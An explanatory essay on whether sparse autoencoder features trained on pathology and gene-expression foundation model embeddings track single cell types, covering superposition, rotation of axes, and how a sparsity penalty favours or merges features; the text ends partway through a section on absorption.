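# Do sparse dictionary features each track one cell type, where dense network units mix several?

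## Embeddings, cell types and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal numbers of a larger one in a form people can interpret. The method spread through research on language models in 2023, and since 2024 several groups have applied it to networks that process tissue images or measurements of gene activity. Some of the rewritten numbers appear to switch on for only one known cell type, while the numbers inside the original network mostly respond to several types at once. How far this contrast holds depends on the exact claim, which uses terms from both machine learning and biology.

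### Foundation models and their embeddings

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on a great deal of unlabelled data and then reuse for many tasks. For tissue, the data are images of thin slices, usually stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, so developers cut it into small squares called patches. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such models, each trained on millions of patches by self-supervision, which means the training signal came from the images themselves and pathologists did not have to label them.

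The trained model converts each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies a model called PLUTO, whose embedding has 384 entries for a patch about 56 micrometres across. Each entry is called a dense unit because it is nonzero for almost every patch. Le and colleagues inspected all 384 units by eye, comparing patches from the top and bottom 5 per cent of each unit's values, and found that most units tracked a mixture of properties. Unit 27, for instance, rose with larger cells, rounder cells and a purple rather than red background.

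Gene-expression models also produce embeddings, by compressing data from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell separately. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, works mainly with multiDGD, which represents a bone-marrow cell by only 20 numbers. Each input to multiDGD is a single cell of one type, whereas a patch can contain several types, such as plasma cells and fibroblasts.

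### Cell types

A cell type is a class of cells that share a function, an appearance under the microscope and a pattern of active genes. Five types recur in the tissue-image work because Le and colleagues counted cells with software that recognises them. Lymphocytes, which include B cells and T cells, are small immune cells with a round, dark nucleus that nearly fills the cell. Plasma cells develop from B cells, secrete antibodies and have an off-centre nucleus in pale blue cytoplasm. Macrophages are larger immune cells that engulf microbes and debris. Fibroblasts are long, thin cells that make collagen, the fibrous material between other cells. Cancer cells are the tumour's own cells, and they vary in appearance more than the other four types because they keep some traits of the tissue they came from.

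A second way to define cell types is by their marker genes, which one type expresses much more strongly than others do. Vilars and colleagues use this method, with MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 as the markers for plasma cells. Their list has 52 types, 31 of them immune, so it divides the immune system much more finely than the five-type list does.

### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input by way of an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the code is usually much longer than the input, but for any single input nearly all of its entries are zero. The simplest version, which Schuster calls "vanilla", takes three lines. Write x for the embedding, z for the code and x̂ for the reconstruction:

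z = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = V z + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The encoder, in the first line, multiplies the embedding by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Entry i of the code is therefore active only when a particular weighted sum of dense units passes a threshold.

The second line is the linear decoder. It rebuilds the embedding by multiplying each of the few active entries by the matching column of V and adding the results to a constant c. Each column is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of dense units.

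Training minimises the third line. Its first term is the squared reconstruction error. Its second term is the sum of the activations times a constant λ, which is an L1 penalty because no activation is negative. With the error term alone, the code could use thousands of small activations at once. The penalty discourages this, and a larger λ discourages it more strongly. Le and colleagues report results for λ = 0.004.

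Each entry of z is a feature. Training uses no cell-type labels, so researchers find out whether a feature tracks plasma cells, for example, by comparing its activations with cell counts afterwards.

The expansion factor is the length of the code divided by the length of the embedding. Le and colleagues used 8, which gives 3,072 features for 384 dense units. The TopK variant drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of the code, setting the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. Dead features are entries that stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90 per cent of a dictionary when they took no countermeasures, and in Schuster's bone-marrow SAE 5,318 of 10,000 features remained active.

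### Monosemantic relative to what?

A unit or feature is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated categories, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a dense unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the unit's value changes the network's behaviour with respect to each concept. Le and colleagues rely on correlation and leave such interventions to future work, as do Vilars and colleagues. "Responds to" therefore means here that the activation goes up when the category is present.

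The terms "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" have meaning only relative to a list of categories. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) notes that "monosemantic" has no consensus definition, and that in practice researchers assemble one set of inputs per category and check whether a unit activates on only one of the sets. The answer can change with how finely the categories are divided. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that a unit active for both cats and dogs is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species.

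The measured amount of mixing also depends on the list of categories. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 80 most active units for each category and measured the share common to every category. In the base language model, the share was around 38 per cent for four parts of speech and nearly 9 per cent for 14 topics of encyclopaedia entries. Part of that gap arises because 14 sets are less likely than four to all share a unit, so a score is uninformative without its list. An SAE with about 16,000 features reduced the share for parts of speech to roughly 18 per cent, which still leaves a good deal of mixing.

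The same thing happens with cells. A feature that responds equally to B cells and T cells is monosemantic on the five-type list, where both count as lymphocytes, and polysemantic on any list that separates them. A feature could also pass a test on the five cell types while responding to something not on the list, such as mast cells or a fold in the tissue. This is plausible because some of the SAE features that Le and colleagues examined were for blur, tissue folds and red stain.

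### Three demands in one claim

"One feature for one cell type" combines three conditions, and some can hold without the others. Selectivity means that the feature is active only when the type is present. Coverage means that the feature is active whenever the type is present. Uniqueness means that exactly one feature tracks the type.

Writers often conflate selectivity, coverage and uniqueness. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) describes monosemantic neurons as corresponding one-to-one with their input features, although a monosemantic unit strictly needs only selectivity. Vilars and colleagues assume that a model represents a cell type if some feature is active where the type is, "and only there". This combines coverage and selectivity but does not require uniqueness.

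Some invented numbers show how the demands separate. Take 1,000 patches, of which 100 contain plasma cells.

| What the SAE contains | Selectivity | Coverage | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, each active on a different 40 plasma cell patches and nowhere else | Yes (40 of 40) | No (40 of 100) | No |
| Two features, each active on all 100 plasma cell patches and on 400 others | No (100 of 500) | Yes (100 of 100) | No |
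| One feature, active on 20 plasma cell patches and 60 others; no other feature responds to plasma cells | No (20 of 80) | No (20 of 100) | Yes |
| One feature, active on 95 plasma cell patches and 5 others; no other feature responds to plasma cells | Yes (95 of 100) | Yes (95 of 100) | Yes |

Real cases come close to each row. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in their language model. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens (the fragments into which the model splits text) but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, rising to 98 per cent at high activations. The feature is therefore selective, but it was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. Several features divide the category between them, which explains both the gaps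 in coverage and the lack of uniqueness here.

Anything that is active nearly everywhere easily achieves high coverage. In PLUTO, the dense unit most strongly linked to plasma cells rises with their number, but also with the numbers of lymphocytes and macrophages. An observer therefore cannot tell from a high value which of the three types is in the patch.

Uniqueness without the other two properties is mostly an artefact of the method, because a search for the best match always returns one. Vilars and colleagues assign every cell type the group of similar features that follows it best, so even mast cells get a group, although the best-matching groups in the tissue models have an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.04 with them. One match per type is therefore not evidence of a one-to-one code. The reverse also happened, with poor selectivity reducing uniqueness. When they ranked groups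 by correlation alone, the 52 cell types shared between 34 and 43 groups, depending on the model, because the best group for one type often also followed neighbouring types in the tissue.

For the last row, the nearest example is again from language. Bricken and colleagues report a dictionary in which only one feature is devoted to DNA sequences (long strings of A, T, C and G). That feature's activations correlate at 0.8 with a simple statistical test for such strings. The correlation is imperfect partly because the test misses sequences broken up by spaces or punctuation.

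Uniqueness, like selectivity, depends on the list of categories. Schuster found several features for B cells among the 20 most active features that favour a single cell type. These features are clearly not unique if B cells count as one category. But the data include three kinds of B cell, and Schuster describes a separate feature for each, so the match between features and cell types looks much closer to one-to-one on a finer list.

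### Why cell types make a good test

Checking any of these demands requires evidence of where the category occurs that doesn't come from the network under study. For cells, Vilars and colleagues get this evidence from Xenium, a laboratory platform that records the position of each RNA molecule it detects from a chosen panel of genes. They use it on the same slice of tissue that appears in the image, so they can see where plasma cell markers are active and compare that map with a feature's activations. The image model and the SAE never receive the gene data.

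Language model researchers can seldom do this. Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script and DNA partly because the characters define the category, and they say a comparable test for, say, text about fantasy games would be hard to write. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets for properties they expected a good SAE to find, and they acknowledge that this assumes a lot about which features are natural. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines its own reference concepts, each of which pairs a grammatical position with a word. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) adds experiments on synthetic data because nobody knows the true representation of a concept such as truthfulness.

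The biological references differ in how independent they are. Le and colleagues took their cell counts from PathExplore, a machine-learning model that uses the same images as PLUTO. If both models mistake some lymphocytes for plasma cells because of the same visual cue, the shared error will look like agreement. In single-cell data, the type labels usually derive from the same gene counts that the network takes as input. Xenium avoids both problems but measures only the genes on its panel. Vilars and colleagues could not score fibroblasts because their panels lacked COL1A2, a main marker of that cell type.

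## Why a dense unit responds to several cell types

A dense unit can respond to several cell types for two reasons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than units, so some units represent several. But units also mix cell types when there are enough units, because training often does nothing to align cell types with individual units. Writers tend to conflate the two causes. Schuster, for instance, illustrates superposition with three concepts in a two-dimensional embedding, which is a shortage of dimensions, but also describes it as each concept being a linear combination of all dimensions, which can happen without a shortage.

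### A free choice of axes

Suppose that a network has two dense units for two quantities, the amount a of plasma cells in a patch and the amount b of fibroblasts. It could keep a in unit 1 and b in unit 2. It could just as well keep

unit 1 = (a + b)/√2

unit 2 = (a − b)/√2

Unit 1 now rises with either cell type, while unit 2 rises with plasma cells and falls with fibroblasts, so both units are mixed. The embedding has lost no information, because (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 equals a and (unit 1 − unit 2)/√2 equals b. A linear readout, meaning any later step that takes weighted sums of the units, can therefore recover both amounts exactly. The next layer of a network normally starts with weighted sums, so it can include this correction in its existing weights. The networks with pure and mixed units then have the same outputs and the same training loss, so training does not favor either.

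The mixed code is the pure code with its axes rotated by 45 degrees and one of them flipped. The directions for plasma cells and fibroblasts are still at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats mixing as a property of the coordinate system, unlike the angles between directions, which stay the same under any rotation.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument for any number of units. The columns of a matrix W are the directions of the stored concepts. In the paper's simplest network, the output depends on W only through WᵀW, the table of dot products between directions. Multiplying W by a rotation O leaves that table unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Infinitely many networks therefore produce the same outputs, and nearly all of them have units that mix several concepts.

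PLUTO's embedding has 384 dimensions, so a direction picked at random has a component of roughly 1/√384, or 5 per cent of its length, along each unit. If the five cell types lay along such directions, each would slightly affect nearly every unit, which fits the mixtures that Le and colleagues saw. But 384 dimensions have room for 384 directions at right angles, so five cell types alone could not cause a shortage of dimensions. Mixed units are evidence of a shortage only if it has been ruled out that the cell types' directions are simply rotated relative to the units.

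### Where the axes do matter

Rotating the code can lose information once a network processes each unit separately, as ReLU does when it sets negative values to zero. Pure units pass through ReLU unchanged because amounts of cells are never negative. In the rotated code, a patch with one plasma cell and one fibroblast gives the pair (√2, 0). A patch with two fibroblasts and no plasma cells gives (√2, −√2), which ReLU also turns into (√2, 0), so the two patches become indistinguishable. Aligning cell types with units avoids this loss, so training can favor that alignment. Researchers call unit axes favored in this way a privileged basis.

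Units can still mix concepts despite the push towards the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten concepts, five hidden units and a ReLU on each unit. When every concept was active in at least half of the inputs, each unit held one concept. When concepts were active in only 5 to 8 per cent of inputs, the five units held eight concepts, and all five were mixed. Most units in real language models are hard to describe, even though these models also have elementwise nonlinearities. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain the 307,000 units of GPT-2 with short descriptions written by GPT-4. Only 5,203 of the descriptions captured more than half of a unit's variance.

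Researchers seldom take embeddings from a layer of this kind. Most foundation models are transformers, and their embeddings usually come from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through its own matrices, so those matrices can compensate for a rotation of the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a language model with 200 million parameters. They inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream, trained the model from scratch, and got essentially the same performance as without the rotations.

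Ordinary training nevertheless gives the stream some preferred axes. In the same study, 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. They found that the normalisation steps and rounding errors were not responsible.

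Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained a 12-million-parameter model with Adam and again with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale weights separately. They measured excess kurtosis, a statistic for extreme values that should be about zero when the axes are arbitrary. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. This establishes Adam as the cause in a small model, but the finding is about a few outlying coordinates, so it gives little reason to expect a concept such as "plasma cell" to have its own unit.

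### Three cell types in two dimensions

No rotation can make the units pure if a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The smallest instructive case has three cell types in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 placed 120 degrees apart:

plasma cells: (1, 0)

fibroblasts: (−0.5, 0.87)

macrophages: (−0.5, −0.87)

The embedding of a patch is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of its cell type. Unit 1 is therefore 1 for a patch with only plasma cells and −0.5 for a patch with only fibroblasts or only macrophages. A decoder can estimate the amount of one type by taking the dot product of the embedding with that type's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

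| Cell types in the patch | Dot products (plasma, fibroblast, macrophage) | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Plasma cells and fibroblasts, equal amounts | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three, equal amounts | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a patch contains only one type, the threshold removes the interference and the decoder recovers the amount exactly. When it contains two types in equal amounts, the decoder detects both but halves the amounts. When the amounts are very unequal, the decoder misses the rarer type. For example, with ten plasma cells and four fibroblasts, the fibroblast dot product is 4 − 5 = −1, which the threshold sets to zero. A better decoder could still recover the amounts in any patch that lacks at least one type, because only one set of amounts containing a zero fits a given embedding.

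When all three types are present in equal amounts, their directions cancel and the embedding is the same as for a patch with no cells. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

### Why superposition needs sparse inputs

The triangle pays off only if such coincidences are rare. Suppose that each cell type is present, in amount 1, with probability p and independently of the others. The threshold decoder's squared error is 0 for one type, 0.5 for two types and 3 for all three. Its expected error is

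3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two of the types an axis each, drop the third, and always guess its average, p. The expected error is then p(1 − p). At p = 0.05 the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048. The errors are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.5 the triangle's is larger, 0.56 against 0.25. The triangle does better when types are rare because sharing causes errors only when types coincide, which happens at a rate of about p², whereas dropping a type gives an error of about p.

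This account comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks to compress artificial concepts and restore them. Others had speculated about superposition, but these experiments demonstrated it. With five concepts and two dimensions, the network trained on dense inputs kept the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four concepts as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A purely linear network never stored more concepts than it had dimensions, because it had no threshold to remove the interference between concepts.

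Whether a concept shares a dimension depends on its importance as well as its rarity. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found that the best allocation in a simpler network gives the most important concepts a full dimension each and the least important none. Concepts in between can share dimensions if they are sparse enough. If tissue models follow the same rule, a rare type such as mast cells is more likely to share than cancer cells, which appear in a large share of tumour patches and matter for most tasks. Superposition is harder with patches than with single-cell data because a patch can contain several cell types at once, while each single-cell input contains only one.

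The triangle exaggerates the overlap that a real embedding needs. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower limit on the largest overlap. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) in absolute value. For three directions in two dimensions, this limit is 0.5, the triangle's value. For 3,072 directions in 384 dimensions, the sizes of Le and colleagues' dictionary and PLUTO's embedding, it is only 0.048. Overlaps that small do little harm individually, but they add up when many concepts are active at once, so the inputs must still be sparse.

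Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how much of this carries over to real networks. They found that in a network trained to compute absolute values, many mixed units had a large weight for one concept and small weights for others. The highest activations of such a unit all seem to show the same concept, and the mixing appears only at weaker activations, so someone labeling the unit by eye could miss it by looking only at the top examples.

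### Mixing by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on a shortage of units. A network starts with random weights, so one unit may happen to respond slightly to two unrelated concepts, and training then strengthens both responses. Using theory and experiments, they show that this "incidental polysemanticity" arises even when there are enough units for every concept, and that regularisation (a penalty that keeps activations or weights small) and noise in the units can each produce it.

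Chance alone could make some units respond to several cell types. As a rough estimate, if each of n concepts starts out matched at random to one of m units, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is n(n − 1)/(2m). For the 52 cell types of Vilars and colleagues and 384 units, that is about 3.5 pairs. For 384 concepts it is about 190 pairs, even though each concept could have had its own unit. Chance overlaps could therefore be common in an embedding that stores hundreds of tissue properties, but they would rarely involve two types from a list of five.

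In an accidental collision, two concepts both lie along one unit, so their directions overlap. This differs from a rotation because no rotation can separate the concepts, and from superposition because other dimensions remain free. As in the triangle, the overlap does harm mainly when both concepts are present, so training does little to undo a collision between concepts that rarely occur together.

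### What later work found

Two newer experiments, both described by Shi and colleagues, support the shortage account by varying the number of units. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) varied the width of small classifiers and found that the directions became orthogonal once there were as many dimensions as classes. Kong and colleagues (2026) split units into more numerous, sparser ones without adding nonzero weights. Measured mixing fell and accuracy rose, especially where the units had been most overloaded.

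Positive overlap can also help when concepts tend to occur together, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Their networks placed related concepts in clusters when the embedding was small or when training penalised large weights. Immune cells often gather in the same inflamed tissue, so a tissue model might store plasma cells and lymphocytes in nearby directions for this reason. A unit that responds to both would then reflect their co-occurrence in the slides.

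Some units may also appear to mix cell types because the categories separate cells that share a feature. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines language model units that seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs share a word with several meanings. The closest parallel in tissue would be a unit that responds to small, round, dark nuclei, and therefore to both B cells and T cells.

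*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists rotation, redundancy caused by training noise, and superposition as competing explanations, and adopts superposition as a working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. If a linear probe reads all five cell types accurately and independently, there is enough room for those five. A failed probe doesn't show that there is too little room, because the types may still be present in a form that needs a threshold to read, as in the triangle.

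### When mixing is useful

Neuroscientists have argued that mixing can be an advantage in itself. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) found that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and flexible behaviour, respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. They call this mixed selectivity. The benefit depends on the mixing being nonlinear, meaning that the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts.

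A linear readout cannot detect patches that contain plasma cells or fibroblasts but not both if its only inputs are a and b, which are 1 when plasma cells and fibroblasts, respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. For any weighted sum of a and b, the values for the two patches with exactly one type add up to the same total as the values for the patch with both and the patch with neither. A single threshold therefore cannot have the first two values above it and the other two below. With an extra unit that responds to the product ab, the readout can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 for patches with exactly one type and 0 for the others. There are 16 ways to divide the four kinds of patch into two groups, and a linear readout can make 14 of them from a and b alone and all 16 with the extra unit.

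The product unit helps by adding a dimension. The four kinds of patch lie in a plane when the only units are a and b, but not once the product unit is included. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that a population of highly specialised neurons has too few dimensions for a linear readout to produce many responses that depend on several variables. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, add that nonlinear mixing can make transmission more reliable when individual neurons are noisy.

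None of this justifies the mixing that a rotation produces. The units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are weighted sums of a and b, so a linear readout can do exactly as much with them as with the pure units. The biological evidence also varies, and *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both brain areas it compares. In a model by Orhan and Ma (2015), which Shi and colleagues summarise, mixing made individual stimuli harder to recover from noisy neurons, and counting plasma cells requires that kind of recovery.

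### Mixed units and distributed codes

A mixed unit responds to several cell types. A distributed code spreads one cell type over several units. The formula that Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, give for a dense unit makes the difference visible. Leaving out a constant, it is

xⱼ = Wⱼ₁a₁ + Wⱼ₂a₂ + … + Wⱼₙaₙ

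where xⱼ is unit j, aᵢ is the amount of concept i, and Wⱼᵢ is the weight between them. Unit j is mixed if row j of W has more than one nonzero weight. Concept i has a distributed code if column i has more than one.

A distributed code and a mixed unit can each occur without the other. If only plasma cells drive units 1 and 2, the code for plasma cells is distributed and both units are pure. If plasma cells push unit 1 up and fibroblasts push it down, and neither affects any other unit, then unit 1 is mixed but neither type has a distributed code. The ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues had both when its inputs were very sparse. Each of its ten concepts corresponded to a different pair of the five units, so every unit took part in four concepts. Examining one unit at a time would have revealed only mixtures, although each pair identified a single concept.

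A rotated embedding also has both properties, usually across hundreds of units. Judging the embedding by its purest unit therefore underestimates how well it separates cell types. A sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for a direction that no single dense unit matches.

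## Why a sparsity penalty favours one category per feature, and when it does not

An embedding's axes are often arbitrary because a linear readout works equally well after any rotation. An SAE's L1 penalty removes some of that freedom because the sum of absolute activations changes when the code is rotated. If most patches contain only one of two cell types, the sum is lowest when each feature tracks one type. If the types usually occur together, or if one is a subtype of the other, the penalty can favour features that match neither.

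### The cost of an aligned and a rotated code

Suppose again that a patch contains an amount a of plasma cells and b of fibroblasts, and that the embedding stores them along two perpendicular directions. An aligned code has the features a and b, while a rotated code has the features (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both codes reconstruct the embedding exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. For now, activations can be negative, and the penalty counts their absolute values. Every decoder column has length 1, because an SAE could otherwise halve its penalty by halving the activations and doubling the columns.

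| Cell types in the patch | Aligned code | Cost | Rotated code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells only | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Fibroblasts only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Both, equal amounts | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 |

The rotated code has a higher sparsity penalty when one type is present, because it spreads a single amount over two features. Its penalty is lower for the equal mixture, where one feature covers both types. A penalty on squared activations would be the same for both codes, since the squares add up to 1 for each type alone and 2 for the mixture.

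If a share q of the non-empty patches contain only one type and the rest contain both, the aligned code's average sparsity penalty is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q. The rotated code's penalty is always √2, so the aligned code's average penalty is lower when q is above 2 − √2, or about 59 per cent.

Smaller rotations do not change this threshold. A rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees has an average penalty of (2 − q) cos θ + q sin θ, which rises and then falls as θ increases, so the code with the lowest penalty is always at one end of the range. Because the penalty peaks between the ends, training, which moves in small steps, can settle at the end with the higher penalty.

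Unequal amounts favour the aligned code further. For amounts a and b, the penalty is a + b in the aligned code and √2 times the larger amount in the rotated one, so the rotated code has the lower penalty only if the smaller amount is more than 41 per cent of the larger. For a patch with ten plasma cells and four fibroblasts, the penalty is 14 in the aligned code and 14.14 in the rotated one.

### What the calculation assumes

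The penalty favours one category per feature only if the categories are rare enough. If two types each appear in a patch with probability p, independently of each other, the aligned code has the lower average penalty when p is below 2 − √2, or about 59 per cent. If each type appears in 80 per cent of patches, only a third of the non-empty patches contain a single type, and the aligned code's average penalty across non-empty patches is 1.67, which is higher than the alternative's. Cancer cells could easily be this common in tumour samples.

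The cell types must also occur apart. Two types that each appear in only 5 per cent of patches would still fail if they always appeared in the same patches, because q would be zero. Single-cell data are the ideal case, with q at 100 per cent. In tissue images, q depends on patch size, since a smaller patch holds fewer cells and therefore fewer types.

Finally, the types must combine linearly, meaning that the embedding of a mixed patch is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its parts. If the network adds a separate response to the combination, neither code can reconstruct the mixed patch, and the SAE can reduce its error by adding a third feature for the combination. Milder departures from linearity only change the value of q above which the aligned code has the lower penalty. For example, that value is 50 per cent if the network rescales every embedding to length 1.

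Most SAEs use ReLU, which sets the −0.71 in the table to zero. In the rotated code, a patch with only fibroblasts then becomes (0.71, 0), which the decoder turns into half a unit of each cell type, with a squared error of 0.5. A third feature for (b − a)/√2 would remove the error, but the rotated code would then need three dictionary entries instead of the aligned code's two. Non-negative activations therefore favour the aligned code when dictionary entries are scarce and each cell type sometimes occurs alone.

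### Sparse codes for images and an energy cost

Sparse coding is much older than its use on language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained an algorithm to rebuild natural images from a few active components. Each learned component responded to structure at a particular place, orientation and scale, as simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals do. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) covers codes that, like an SAE's, are longer than the input.

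Alignment can also arise without a sparsity penalty. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) derive it in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* from two conditions: activations cannot be negative, and the network minimises its energy, the average sum of squared activations. For example, two independent quantities might vary evenly between −1 and 1. A unit that follows one of them needs a constant offset of 1 to stay non-negative. A unit that follows their sum divided by √2 can fall to −1.41, so it needs an offset of 1.41. The energy per unit is the variance plus the square of the offset, which is 1.33 for the aligned unit and 2.33 for the mixed one.

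The general theorem assumes that the total variance is fixed and that each unit is a linear function of the quantities. Under these assumptions, energy is lowest when every unit follows at most one quantity, though several units may follow the same one.

A second theorem, about networks that receive only mixtures of the quantities, requires the units to be linear. The published version did not state this assumption, and a later correction includes a counterexample in which four ReLU units that all mix two quantities can predict the data perfectly with half the energy of the best linear units. An SAE's features also have a ReLU threshold, so these theorems do not apply to them directly.

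Whittington and colleagues also tried a sparsity penalty on quantities of this kind and found that it did not align the units. This is because a quantity that varies continuously between −1 and 1 is almost never zero, so two of them are nearly always nonzero together. The aligned code then has an average L1 penalty of 1, which is higher than the rotated code's 0.94. Sparsity helps with cell types only because many cell types are absent from most inputs.

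Their last theorem covers categories that occur one at a time with equal frequency, the situation closest to single-cell data. For a readout of fixed total weight, energy is lowest when each unit responds to at most one category. This is because categories are easiest to tell apart when their activation patterns are at right angles, and two non-negative patterns are at right angles only if no unit is active in both.

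### When only one sparse code exists

An aligned code may be cheap without being the only good one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which it is the only one. They assume that each input is a weighted sum of columns from a fixed dictionary, with at most k columns in use at a time. A learned dictionary of the same size must equal the original, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if three conditions hold:

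- Two different codes with at most k active entries never give the same input. This requires any 2k columns to be linearly independent.
- The data include enough varied examples of every possible combination of k entries.
- The learned dictionary rebuilds every example exactly with at most k active entries.

The case k = 2 shows why the combinations matter. Patches with plasma cells and fibroblasts in varying amounts fill a plane in the embedding space, and patches with plasma cells and macrophages fill another. The planes meet in a line, the direction for plasma cells. A dictionary that rebuilds every patch from two columns must have a column along that line.

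Real embeddings can fail to meet each of these conditions. Linear independence limits k, the number of active features per cell, to half the number of dimensions. The single-cell model multiDGD has 20 dimensions, so k can be at most 10, but Schuster reports an average of 185.7. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that this SAE's features are the only possible ones.

The number of examples needed is another obstacle. For five cell types and k = 2 there are ten pairs, and three random examples of each are enough, for a total of 30 patches. For 3,072 entries with 10 active at a time, the same rule requires about 2 × 10²⁹ patches. Hillar and Sommer note that far fewer examples than their bounds require seem to suffice in experiments. A more serious problem is that some combinations never occur, however large the dataset. For example, no patch contains plasma cells without immune cells.

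Exact reconstruction is also unrealistic, since SAEs always leave some error. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which sparse coding succeeded despite inexact measurements, but they leave the theorem for noisy data to future work. They also do not prove that training finds the unique dictionary when one exists. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates whether a unique solution exists from whether training finds it. In its analysis, two SAE training runs on different amounts of data converge to the same features only if the loss has a single best set of features and training reaches it.

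### Merged features for types that share tissue

When the dictionary has spare entries, the penalty can favour a feature for a combination of cell types. Suppose an SAE has one feature for plasma cells and one for lymphocytes, and adds a third along their combined direction. The penalty for a patch with equal amounts of both falls from 2 to 1.41, while the penalty for a patch with a single type stays at 1. The three-feature code therefore has a lower total penalty than the code with one feature per type whenever mixed patches exist, even if they are a small minority.

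A merged feature reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59 on each mixed patch, so the total reduction is largest for cell types that often share tissue, such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. The merged feature is inactive on patches that contain only one of the two types, so it has poor coverage as a plasma cell detector. It also cannot distinguish plasma cells from the lymphocytes beside them. The single-type features lose coverage too, because they are inactive on the mixed patches.

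*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a similar example from Till (2024), in which an SAE has features for "red" and "triangle" and learns a third for "red triangle". The third feature makes the code sparser but adds no information.

### Absorption

No spare entry is needed when one category contains another, as immune cells include plasma cells. Suppose one direction represents what all immune cells share and a second, at right angles to it, represents what sets plasma cells apart. A patch with plasma cells contains both directions, so separate features for "immune cell" and "plasma cell" incur a total penalty of 2.

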